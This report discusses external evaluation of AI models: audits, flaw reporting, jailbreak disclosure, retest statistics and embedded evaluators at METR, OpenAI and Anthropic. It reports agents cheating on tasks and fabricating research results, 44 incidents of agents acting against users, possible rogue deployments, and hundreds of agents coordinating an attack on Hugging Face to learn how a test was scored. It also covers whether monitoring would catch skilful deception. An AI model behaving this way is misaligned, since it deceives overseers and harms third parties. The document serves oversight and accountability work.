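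The reviewers read an early draft of the research paper and non-public details of the training data, and had one hour to question its authors. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they submitted 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. OpenAI added training data on troubleshooting laboratory procedures and tested that skill with new questions the model wouldn't have seen in training. It also replaced an outdated virology test, tried stronger software around the model in its cyber tests, and reported refusals separately from other failures. After these changes, OpenAI still concluded that the model did not reach its "High" danger threshold in biology or cybersecurity.

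The model card gives reasons for refusing the other three urgent recommendations.

| Recommendation | OpenAI's reason for refusing |
|---|---|
| In every evaluation, let the model make several attempts and keep the best | It had partly done such experiments elsewhere and expected little from repeating everything |
| Remove ProtocolQA, a test of troubleshooting published lab procedures, from the danger thresholds, because it covers the real risk imperfectly | The test gave a signal that nothing else did, and wider changes to the thresholds were out of scope for this release |
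| Estimate how far the open model could fill in answers that closed models refuse to give | Closed models already answered most of the harmless substitute tasks, so the comparison would reveal little |

The main benefit of publishing these reasons is that readers can dispute them. The second reason deserves the most scrutiny. OpenAI kept ProtocolQA as a required part of the assessment, and the model stayed below the "High" threshold partly because it was weak at troubleshooting complex procedures. Dropping the test could therefore have made the threshold easier to reach. OpenAI's reason may still be right, and the new test of the same skill partly addresses the concern, but refusing to drop ProtocolQA also favoured the conclusion that allowed the release.

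OpenAI later wrote that it had explained the recommendations it did not adopt, but the model card contains no reasons for the eight less urgent ones. The card's list of changes has ten entries, not 11, and doesn't show which recommendation each entry addresses. A numbered table listing every recommendation, decision and reason would have avoided both problems.

The scope of the review also affects the score. METR reports that OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using obtainable data. A reviewer could not, for example, recommend an experiment that needed two months of new laboratory data. The reviewers may therefore have had concerns that the 22 recommendations didn't cover, so acting on half of the recommendations doesn't mean that OpenAI addressed half of their concerns.

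### Do companies improve after a public audit?

In the cases so far, the developers had invited the testers in. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) studied companies that were audited without an invitation. The audit, Gender Shades, tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, and found far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

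In May 2017, the original auditors tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that sells Face++, on a set of parliamentarians' photographs balanced by gender and skin type. In December they sent the companies the paper with the company names removed, and in February 2018 they published it with the names included. IBM took 66 days to release a new version, Microsoft 189 and Megvii 190.

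Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference between each product's highest and lowest error rates across the groups.

| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
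| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

Error rates fell at all three named companies, most of all for darker-skinned women, where the drop was between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Overall accuracy also rose, so these gains did not require worse performance for other groups.

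The study can't show that the audit caused the improvement. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, and they may have improved just as much from a worse start. Facial analysis was advancing quickly, and the named companies may already have been working on new versions. Five companies are also too few to separate the effect of being named from other differences between them. However, IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates, so it likely had some influence. Buolamwini, who had led the original audit, had an interest in showing that it worked, but others could check the measured error rates.

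The improvement may also have been narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Microsoft and Amazon had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task for which both had released updates after public audits. The paper suggests that audits may encourage companies to repair only the tasks that outsiders test in public. Amazon's update after its own audit is consistent with the idea that naming a company helps, but it doesn't establish cause either.

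IBM's experience shows why a retest needs the original scoring rule. IBM ran its own version of the audit and reported an error rate of 3.5% on darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM had counted only the answers that its software scored at 99% confidence or higher, and the auditors had counted them all. Both figures could be accurate, but only the auditors' figure was comparable with the 2017 result.

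### Reports that get no answer

Sometimes a tester sees no sign that triage has begun. Barton-Cooper says he reported a jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, with screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, and by August 2026 had received only an automated reply. His article with Gleave includes no comment from the company. xAI may have read the report and fixed the flaw without telling him, but he had no way to find out.

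Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers' silence may come from fear of lawsuits as well as from overworked or disorganised staff. They quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that this fear can discourage developers from documenting their models' risks, because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". If a developer confirmed a jailbreak in writing and the jailbreak later helped someone cause harm, a victim's lawyer could use the reply to show that the company had known about it.

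SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm traceable to advanced AI, has been cited as evidence that companies worry about liability. OpenAI testified for the bill in April 2026 and later withdrew its support after a public backlash. Anthropic lobbied against it from the start.

This makes the motive credible, but it does not show that fear of lawsuits explains xAI's silence or any other developer's. Ignoring a report also carries legal risk. The finder keeps a copy, and a company that did nothing after a clear warning may look worse in court than one that investigated and fixed the flaw. Developers also create such records voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it published Apollo's advice. A law that protected prompt, documented repairs might weaken the motive for silence, but broad immunity could also weaken the motive to make repairs.

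Gleave's experience suggests that a developer may reply to a report without fixing the flaw. His organisation, FAR.AI, has contacts at many developers, and he says they do listen. But they set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't promise to act on a particular finding.

A finder who hears nothing should follow up in writing, giving the date of the original report and asking for a reference number. Retesting the flaw on the current version is also worthwhile, because an unexplained change in the failure rate may be the only sign of a repair.

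### How many clean runs show that a flaw is gone

The developer of Assistant 3.2 makes its repair and asks 200 new Portuguese questions, and every reply is in Portuguese. This doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of 200 clean runs in a row is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

A failure rate above 1.5% would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests. The developer can therefore conclude that the rate is probably below 1.5%, which supports its 2% promise. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives a quick approximation of this limit. The Wilson interval from the original report would reach 1.9% here, mainly because it allows for error in both directions, while in a retest the developer only needs to know whether the rate is still too high.

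The developer needs about 600 clean runs to show that the rate is below 0.5%. The table gives the exact number of runs for several rates, along with the number needed if the test allows one failure.

| Rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The developer should choose a row and column before it starts the retest. With one failure in 200 runs, the upper bound is about 2.4%, and the test no longer supports the promise. Like the finder, the developer has to keep to the number it chose rather than adding questions until the result looks acceptable.

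A fall in the failure count can also mislead, because it may be due to chance. If the assistant had failed on eight of the 200 new questions, down from 14, the developer might report that it had nearly halved the problem, but a drop that large would occur roughly one time in ten even if the repair did nothing.

Severe flaws need stricter limits on how often they can occur. A failure rate of 0.5% may be tolerable for replies in the wrong language, but it would mean 5,000 dangerous answers in a million conversations about children's medicine. Confirming a lower rate can take thousands of tests, which is easy if software can score the answers but much harder if a doctor has to read each one.

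### Why the inputs should change

These numbers apply only to the kind of question in the test. If the developer had reused the 200 questions from the library's evidence file, the repair might have worked better on them than on other questions, because the engineers had them while making the repair. A filter might recognise their wording, or the retrained model might have learned their answers. Two hundred clean runs would then be weak evidence of how the model would answer the next question from a real user.

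Repeating only the 14 questions that failed would be worse. Some of them probably failed by bad luck the first time, and a question that fails half the time will pass a single retest half the time, so the developer would see some improvement even if it had changed nothing. The developer can still use those questions, as long as it runs each one many times and reports the results separately.

For the main retest, the developer should draw new questions from the same archive, so that the failure rates before and after the repair are comparable. It should then vary conditions that the first test held constant, such as the length of the conversation, the user's spelling, the use of web search, and access through the mobile app rather than the API. It should count failures separately for each condition, because in a pooled count a large number of easy questions could hide a failure in long conversations.

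The retest should also include requests that the repair might have broken. For example, a filter that forces every reply into Portuguese would pass the main retest, but it would stop Portuguese speakers from getting English translations when they ask for them.

Jailbreaks need a different kind of retest, because attackers deliberately change their inputs to get around a fix. If an attack used to work half the time, five failures in a row are fairly good evidence that the original version now works less often, since the chance of that at the old rate is about 3%. But even six hundred failures with the same text wouldn't show that a modified version would fail. Someone with the skill to adapt the attack has to try, as UK AISI did after each change to OpenAI's safeguards. The useful result is then how much effort and skill a new jailbreak took, rather than a failure rate over fixed inputs.

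Ideally, the original finder takes part in the retest, because they know how the flaw behaved and have less reason than the repair team to want the repair to pass. The developer has to provide the exact version that customers will use, with the same safeguards and settings, and confirm that they match before the test begins.

### What to tell the finder

A finder who hears only that the developer has "resolved" an issue can't tell whether the developer changed the model, the documentation or nothing at all. The reply should explain whether the company reproduced the flaw, what it changed, how it retested the change, and what it left alone. An invented reply to the library might read:

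> We reproduced the flaw on the version you tested, which replied in English to 11 of 200 new Portuguese questions. We changed a standing instruction that contributed to this, and the change is live in the version dated 19 October 2026. We asked that version 600 further questions once each, and none failed under your scoring rule. All 50 requests for an English translation still worked. We have not tested the mobile app or conversations of more than ten turns. You can check the new version through the API, and we would like to hear about any failure you find.

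If the developer decides not to fix a flaw, it should give the finder a reason specific enough to dispute. A finder told that the flaw is "not a security issue" can take it to another channel, and one told that "the failure rate is within our documented limit" can check the figures. The finder can then reply with more evidence or accept the decision.

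## Deciding what to publish, and when

Once the developer has repaired a flaw, or left the report unanswered for months, the finder has to decide what to tell everyone else. A clinic can't protect patients from a chatbot's dosing errors until it hears about them. Researchers can't check a result they haven't seen, and a developer has less reason to fix a flaw quickly when the public doesn't know about it.

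Publication can also do harm. A working jailbreak is as useful to an attacker as to a researcher, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian terrorist group, trains members to jailbreak AI models so they can plan attacks and design explosives. A careless report can expose private data or trade secrets, or wrongly accuse a company, and many people who read the accusation will never see the correction.

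Whether and when to publish a flaw depends mainly on who would gain from knowing about it. Attackers have no use for the Swahili dosing error, while parents would benefit from hearing about it immediately. A finder with no contract could reasonably give the developer a few days to check the facts and then publish everything. The rest of the argument about timing concerns flaws that someone could exploit.

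### Four timing rules

| Rule | Who controls the date | When it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | The finder | The flaw is no use to attackers, or they already have it | Attackers get a working method before any repair exists |
| Fixed deadline | Neither side, once the clock starts | The developer can finish a repair in time | The date arrives and the flaw is still open |
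| Release after repair | The developer | The developer is quick and willing | A developer that never finishes keeps the flaw secret |
| Indefinite secrecy | The developer, usually by contract | Details stay dangerous after the repair | The public never learns that the safeguards failed |

Indefinite secrecy, the default in the biology bounties, can cause the uncontrolled publication it is meant to prevent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X rather than sign away the right to discuss them. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 biology bounty, one Hacker News user wrote that the subject interested them very much, but that signing a nondisclosure agreement in this area "is a lot to ask". Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention a researcher who published six Microsoft vulnerabilities, as a warning of what can follow when a vendor makes legal threats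 or breaks its promises. These are anecdotes, and nobody seems to have counted the testers whom secrecy drives away.

Secrecy also protects less the longer a flaw stays unfixed. If there is a 10% chance each month that an attacker independently finds the same flaw, the chance that one has found it is 27% after three months and 72% after a year. The true monthly chance is unknown and will vary widely. It may not be small for universal jailbreaks, since researchers found tens to hundreds of them in two leading models by combining simple, public techniques.

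### Software deadlines and flaws that stay open

Software researchers traditionally waited a few months before publishing, and could warn other affected parties privately in the meantime. The 2024 proposal for an AI safe harbour adopted the same idea, with an embargo that would usually last 90 days. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe coordinated disclosure as a compromise that researchers and vendors reached after a long struggle. The deadline gives the vendor time to write and test a patch, and gives the finder a publication date that the vendor can't postpone by ignoring emails.

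This works because an ordinary software bug can usually be fixed permanently. Once most customers have installed the patch, the published details endanger only the rest, and other programmers can use those details to avoid the same mistake. The deadline assumes that a vendor making a reasonable effort can reach that point in a few months.

The assumption that customers need time to install a fix is too cautious for some AI flaws. A company that runs its model on its own servers can fix a flaw for nearly all users at once. If the flaw is in a standing instruction, the finder could publish it within days after a retest confirms the fix.

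Some flaws may never be fully repaired. A developer may block the jailbreak in the report but leave its variants working, or lower a failure rate without getting it near zero. With open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the developer can't repair the copies people already have. Testers who wait for a full repair before publishing would then have to keep the flaw secret indefinitely, while those who follow a strict 90-day deadline would publish an attack that still works. Extending the deadline only delays the choice between the two.

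Testers can publish a finding in two parts. They can tell the public that a flaw exists when the disclosure deadline arrives, then decide when, or whether, to explain how to trigger it based on the state of the repair.

### The layers of a finding

A finding has at least four parts: the existence of the flaw, its severity, the evidence for it, and the method that produces it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower confidentiality agreements that divide findings roughly this way, keeping only full prompts and harmful outputs secret after a repair. Their article gives the number of leading models in which researchers found universal jailbreaks and roughly how difficult this was, but it doesn't name the models or include any prompts.

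The schedule below extends their proposal to an exploitable flaw. It assumes that the tester's contract permits each step.

| Layer | Developers with the flaw | Company's board | Government body | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | At once | At once if serious | At once if public safety is at stake | By the deadline, repaired or not |
| Severity | At once | With the existence | With the existence | With the existence |
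| Evidence | At once, each about its own model | In the full report | On request, by a secure route | After the repair, without dangerous outputs |
| Method | At once, by a secure route | Seldom needed | Only if its staff will test the flaw | After a successful retest, or never |

Other developers need the method for reproducing the flaw sooner than anyone else outside the company, because they can't test their own models for it otherwise. The public usually needs the method last. A hospital deciding whether to keep using a model can act on the failure rate and the conditions in which failures occur without knowing the method.

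Brundage and colleagues recommend that boards and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full, unredacted audit report, while outsiders get a summary or a redacted version. Flaw reports normally go to engineers, who may have built the safeguard in question or be working towards a launch date that the findings could delay. A board that also receives the report can ask them why a serious flaw is still open.

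Even the first layer carries some risk, because attackers who learn that a jailbreak exists know that a search would succeed, and a precise account of its severity may help them work out where to look. The finder can reduce this risk by leaving out the kind of technique and the exact subject of the worst answers. But if the finder also kept the jailbreak's existence secret, customers would go on relying on a safeguard that the finder knows is broken.

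An invented notice shows what a finder might publish 90 days after reporting a flaw that the developer has only partly repaired:

> On 2 June 2026 we found a jailbreak that makes Assistant 3.1 help with attacks on computer systems. It worked on 34 of 40 test requests. We told the developer on 3 June. After a repair in July, it worked on 9 of 40 new requests. It also works on another company's model, and that company has our report. We are withholding the prompts, the answers and the second company's name. By 1 December we will publish the prompts or explain why we still think publishing them is unsafe.

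The last sentence matters because a finder who withholds something without a review date has gone back to indefinite secrecy.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR had to separate these layers in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. The report covered the risk that AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would intentionally cause harm inside those companies. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists other evidence, including six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks (one was to hack METR's infrastructure), company statements about training, and incidents the companies had reported privately to METR.

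METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running through a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It says its access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats of its earlier projects.

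The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on negotiating the agreements. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which relays METR's announcement, METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public one. This order lets a company start fixing problems early. But each company also chose what to withhold after reading what its evidence showed, so it could remove the most damaging facts. Agreeing in advance on what to keep secret would leave less room for that.

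METR disclosed that the companies had the right to redact, but it flagged only the redactions it considered most relevant, so readers know there may be gaps but not where they all are.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR graded incidents by how far the agent overstepped its bounds and how deceptive it was, so readers can judge severity even where the underlying records stay private. The total can't be used as a rate or to rank the companies, because they chose which private incidents to share. The main conclusions also describe AI companies as a group, which is enough for a legislator who wants to know whether the problem exists but of little use to a customer choosing between the four.

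Most outside evaluations appear when a developer launches a model. METR's assessment, which covered February and March, came out on 19 May and was not tied to a launch. Its title includes the months it covers, a small precaution that more reports should take. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have every audit finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change.

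### One evaluation, two summaries

Most readers learn about outside tests from the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, METR examined whether the model could speed up AI research. The table compares METR's own summary (2026) with the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

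| | METR | Anthropic's executive summary |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Would the model dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and had AI already done so during its development? | Can the model replace research staff, and has AI caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development? |
| Answer or status | A "preliminary evaluation" | The model is far from replacing staff, and internal measures show no such doubling |
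| Outside work described | Tests on five tasks, with API access for ten business days | "External testing", with no tester, method or duration |
| Link to Anthropic's thresholds | Not meant to verify compliance with any of them | External findings "consistent with this determination" |
| Alignment | Not assessed | Low risk of catastrophic harm, citing Anthropic's own August report |

Anthropic's sentence about external testing may be accurate, but a test's findings can be consistent with a claim even when the test was too limited to refute it. Someone who reads only the executive summary will probably assume that an outsider checked the threshold, which METR explicitly said it had not set out to do.

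METR's summary also appears in the system card. METR drafted it, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version and posted it on its own site. Because both copies are that final version, a reader would need METR's first draft to identify any edits Anthropic made.

Six weeks later METR published a much deeper study of the same question. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. At that share, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier one, just short of the doubling in the system card. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic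 acceleration" threshold.

This shows that readers should have concluded little from ten days of API access. It doesn't prove that the September statement was false, because the later study covered work up to October and the uncertainty is wide enough to support either side.

A developer's figure and a tester's can also differ for innocent reasons. The system card for another Anthropic model, Haiku 5.5, reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, while METR's study found 1.9 times on Anthropic's own benchmark index. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

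### Correcting errors without changing the conclusion

Developers can catch a tester's mistakes about which version was running or how the filters were set. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors, with protection against undue influence on the conclusions. In practice, the difference between correcting an error and exerting undue influence depends on whether evidence can settle the point the company disputes.

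Suppose the library shows its draft to the developer of Assistant 3.2. The developer points out that two of the 14 failures came from the only two questions in the test that asked for an answer in English. The library checks the file, agrees, and drops those two questions. The result becomes 12 failures in 198, or 6.1%, with a 95% interval of 3.5% to 10.3%. The promised 2% is still outside the interval, so the conclusion stands.

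If the developer then asks the library to replace "6.1%" with "a small number of replies", the developer hasn't identified an error, so the library should keep the figure and offer to print the developer's view that the problem is minor. It also helps to save a dated copy of the conclusions before the developer reads them, so the library can later say exactly what changed and why.

A report that nobody at the company has checked is more independent but not necessarily more accurate, because some comments from developers improve the work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they refined part of their methodology and made minor changes to wording after feedback from Anthropic.

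### How to tell whether a finding was softened

Readers can look first for a statement of what the developer was allowed to do to the report and what it did. Jurkovic and colleagues at METR give a good one. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and they changed no conclusions during the publication review. Readers still have to take the reviewers' word for this, but they know how much power the company had. If reviewers write only that the developer "provided feedback", readers can't tell whether it could have stopped publication.

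METR also labels 12 of the 15 model evaluations listed on its site "Partnership" and the other three "No company involvement". Those three all concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR's public record on American models therefore comes almost entirely from work in which the developer took part. That is a reason to read the terms of each report, but it is not evidence that anyone softened one.

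Another useful practice is to mark the conclusions that rest on evidence readers can't see. METR tried to do this in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on specific redactions, but its report relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that it only summarised, and material left out in this way doesn't show up as a redaction. METR said that it had not reviewed whether leaving this material out was appropriate.

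For the same reason, the number of redactions is a poor guide. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they held few secrets that the company might want to remove. METR's November study drew on training data, unreleased models and staff interviews, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Infobae reports that METR told readers this and acknowledged that they would have to trust its judgement more than is ideal. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. That is a serious reason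 to withhold the method from the public, but it applies less to a second evaluator bound by the same confidentiality.

Readers can often learn more from a missing number than from a missing paragraph. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating.

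| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR (2026) published all three estimates and said that none was robust. It could have published only the first, which followed its usual method, and few readers would have suspected a problem. OpenAI also acknowledged in its system card that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results, as R&D World points out.

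METR called the reports of cheating a reassuring sign because OpenAI had detected the misbehaviour and shared it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* criticises METR for spending so much of a short summary on reassurance. METR's inference is reasonable to a point, because monitoring that catches clumsy deception is better than monitoring that misses it. But catching clumsy deception is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch skilful deception, and METR warned that a later model with a cleaner record might have learned to avoid detection. It added that a normal evaluation before release can't settle the question.

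METR says it made no changes to its conclusions or tone in response to OpenAI's review, although OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. If METR's account is right, the reassuring tone was its own choice. Readers can't learn about that kind of softening from a redaction statement, but they can give the tone less weight and go back to the three figures.

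## Reporting from inside the company: embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators can see how the developer's staff trained, tested and used a model. This gives them a better chance than testers who see only the finished model of learning whether it behaves well or has only become good at avoiding detection.

Until recently, companies brought in outside reviewers only after post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes a model's behaviour) and shortly before launch. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that people in the field consider this too late, because reviewers then miss misbehaviour that appears during training or while the company's own staff use the model. The article also cites John Steidley of the research group Palisade Research, who gives the example of a model that does well on a test of whether it resists shutdown. An outsider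 can't tell whether the developer trained the model to do well on that test, but someone with access to the training data could check.

Working inside a company also makes evaluators more dependent on it. The company provides their desks, their laptops and every document they see, and it usually reads the findings before anyone else. As a result, an embedded evaluator may be able to publish less than an ordinary tester, despite having learned far more.

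METR tried embedding an evaluator before the practice became a public issue. METR says one of its staff spent three weeks red-teaming part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and it published a summary in March 2026. Company leaders promised longer and broader visits only after the attack on Hugging Face that July.

### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the agents' first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models had carried out the attack. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. OpenAI then announced that METR would assess how the models had behaved.

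The team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that they had planned a single two-day visit, starting on the evening of 29 July. In their first private report to OpenAI, they raised questions about how the company had assembled the data, so OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August to clarify these and run more experiments. In their second report, they said the data were incomplete. OpenAI invited them again for 15 and 16 August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts, the records of each agent's actions and reasoning.

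The extra visits improved the result. For example, the team had thought that "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages, meant a phase of one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, the team learned that PHASEONE was an agent that had organised much of the work. If the investigation had ended after two days, the public report could have included that mistake.

By the end, the team had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It also concluded that the agents' main goal was to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. The Decoder had earlier described their goal as stealing the test's solutions. Hugging Face could reconstruct the agents' actions on its own systems, but the best evidence of their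 goals was in the reasoning that OpenAI had recorded.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of its infrastructure, its internal investigation and its planned repairs. The day before the first visit, METR had published a proposal for investigating such incidents. The proposal called for interviews with employees and a study of the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The team's report is much more informative about what the agents did than about why OpenAI's training produced agents that would do it.

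The team also admitted that its data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity and that the transcripts were too long for three people to read. It delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it said were often unreliable. Mother Jones quotes a later post in which Greenblatt said these agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The magazine fairly concludes that this was not a complete study. The weakness matters most for findings that required interpretation, such as how much of the activity served each purpose, and much less for the finding that hundreds of agents took part.

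METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI during the investigation. METR could describe the scope and terms of its work, while OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The two tried to agree on wording to mark each redaction. According to the report's front page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

OpenAI also allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although the private report contained more than a hundred. METR paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets. This convention is useful for any evaluator under such a limit because it lets readers see which words are the model's and which are the evaluator's.

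OpenAI commented on more than the confidential material in METR's report, and METR changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this had affected its judgement while drafting and negotiating redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI published a separate report that drew partly on METR's work, but METR did not see it in advance or check its claims.

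### A longer stay under stricter terms

During the same weeks, METR and Redwood also ran a pilot at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

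The researchers found weaknesses in the monitoring and described them in a 61-page internal report. They had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on 22 October, about ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redactions. Readers of the summary therefore can't distinguish what the evaluators left out by agreement from what OpenAI removed. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

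Some secrecy about a monitoring system's weaknesses is reasonable, but disclosing that a redaction exists rarely reveals much. The agreement made with the same company that summer for the Hugging Face investigation let METR say where redactions occurred.

OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI was expanding the monitoring system during the pilot, so the findings apply to the system as it stood on or before 21 July. Testers can usually recheck a flaw in a public chatbot by trying the same questions again later, but they can retest an internal system only from inside the company. An embedding agreement should therefore reserve time for a return visit after the repairs.

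### The September pledges

In an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that OpenAI would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that committed them to outside assessments.

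Six days after the pledges, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as staff of METR, Transluce, SecureBio and FAR.AI, all of whom signed in a personal capacity. Some signatories work for organisations that would embed evaluators, so they have an interest in the terms, but they also know from experience how a company can obstruct an evaluation.

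The letter sets out five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent and control their own reports. AI companies should not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on their findings.
2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with one another or with company staff.
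3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak directly to the company's board. Redaction should have a time limit and protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from lawsuits and funding that doesn't disappear when they displease a company.
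5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including the same systems, data and offices, and candid one-to-one conversations with staff. The only exceptions are for sensitive data that belong to customers and other third parties.

The letter also mentions AEF-1 as an example of how such conditions could become more formal, and describes embedding as a complement to broader access for independent researchers.

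Companies and evaluators agree that some intellectual property should stay secret. The redaction clause leaves open the hardest question, which is how to handle a company's most valuable secrets when they can also be the best evidence about its risks. A source told Reuters that this question was a key sticking point in the negotiations that followed, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators could take their secrets to rivals, a reasonable concern when METR works inside several competitors.

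### Anthropic's arrangements with Accenture and METR

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which is to include model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. Anthropic funds the work directly. Tom's Guide points out that the two companies had already announced a joint business group in December 2025.

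Under an arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encouraged its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

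Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions within narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. The day before the announcement, METR had asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations.

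METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Information for a narrowly scoped investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
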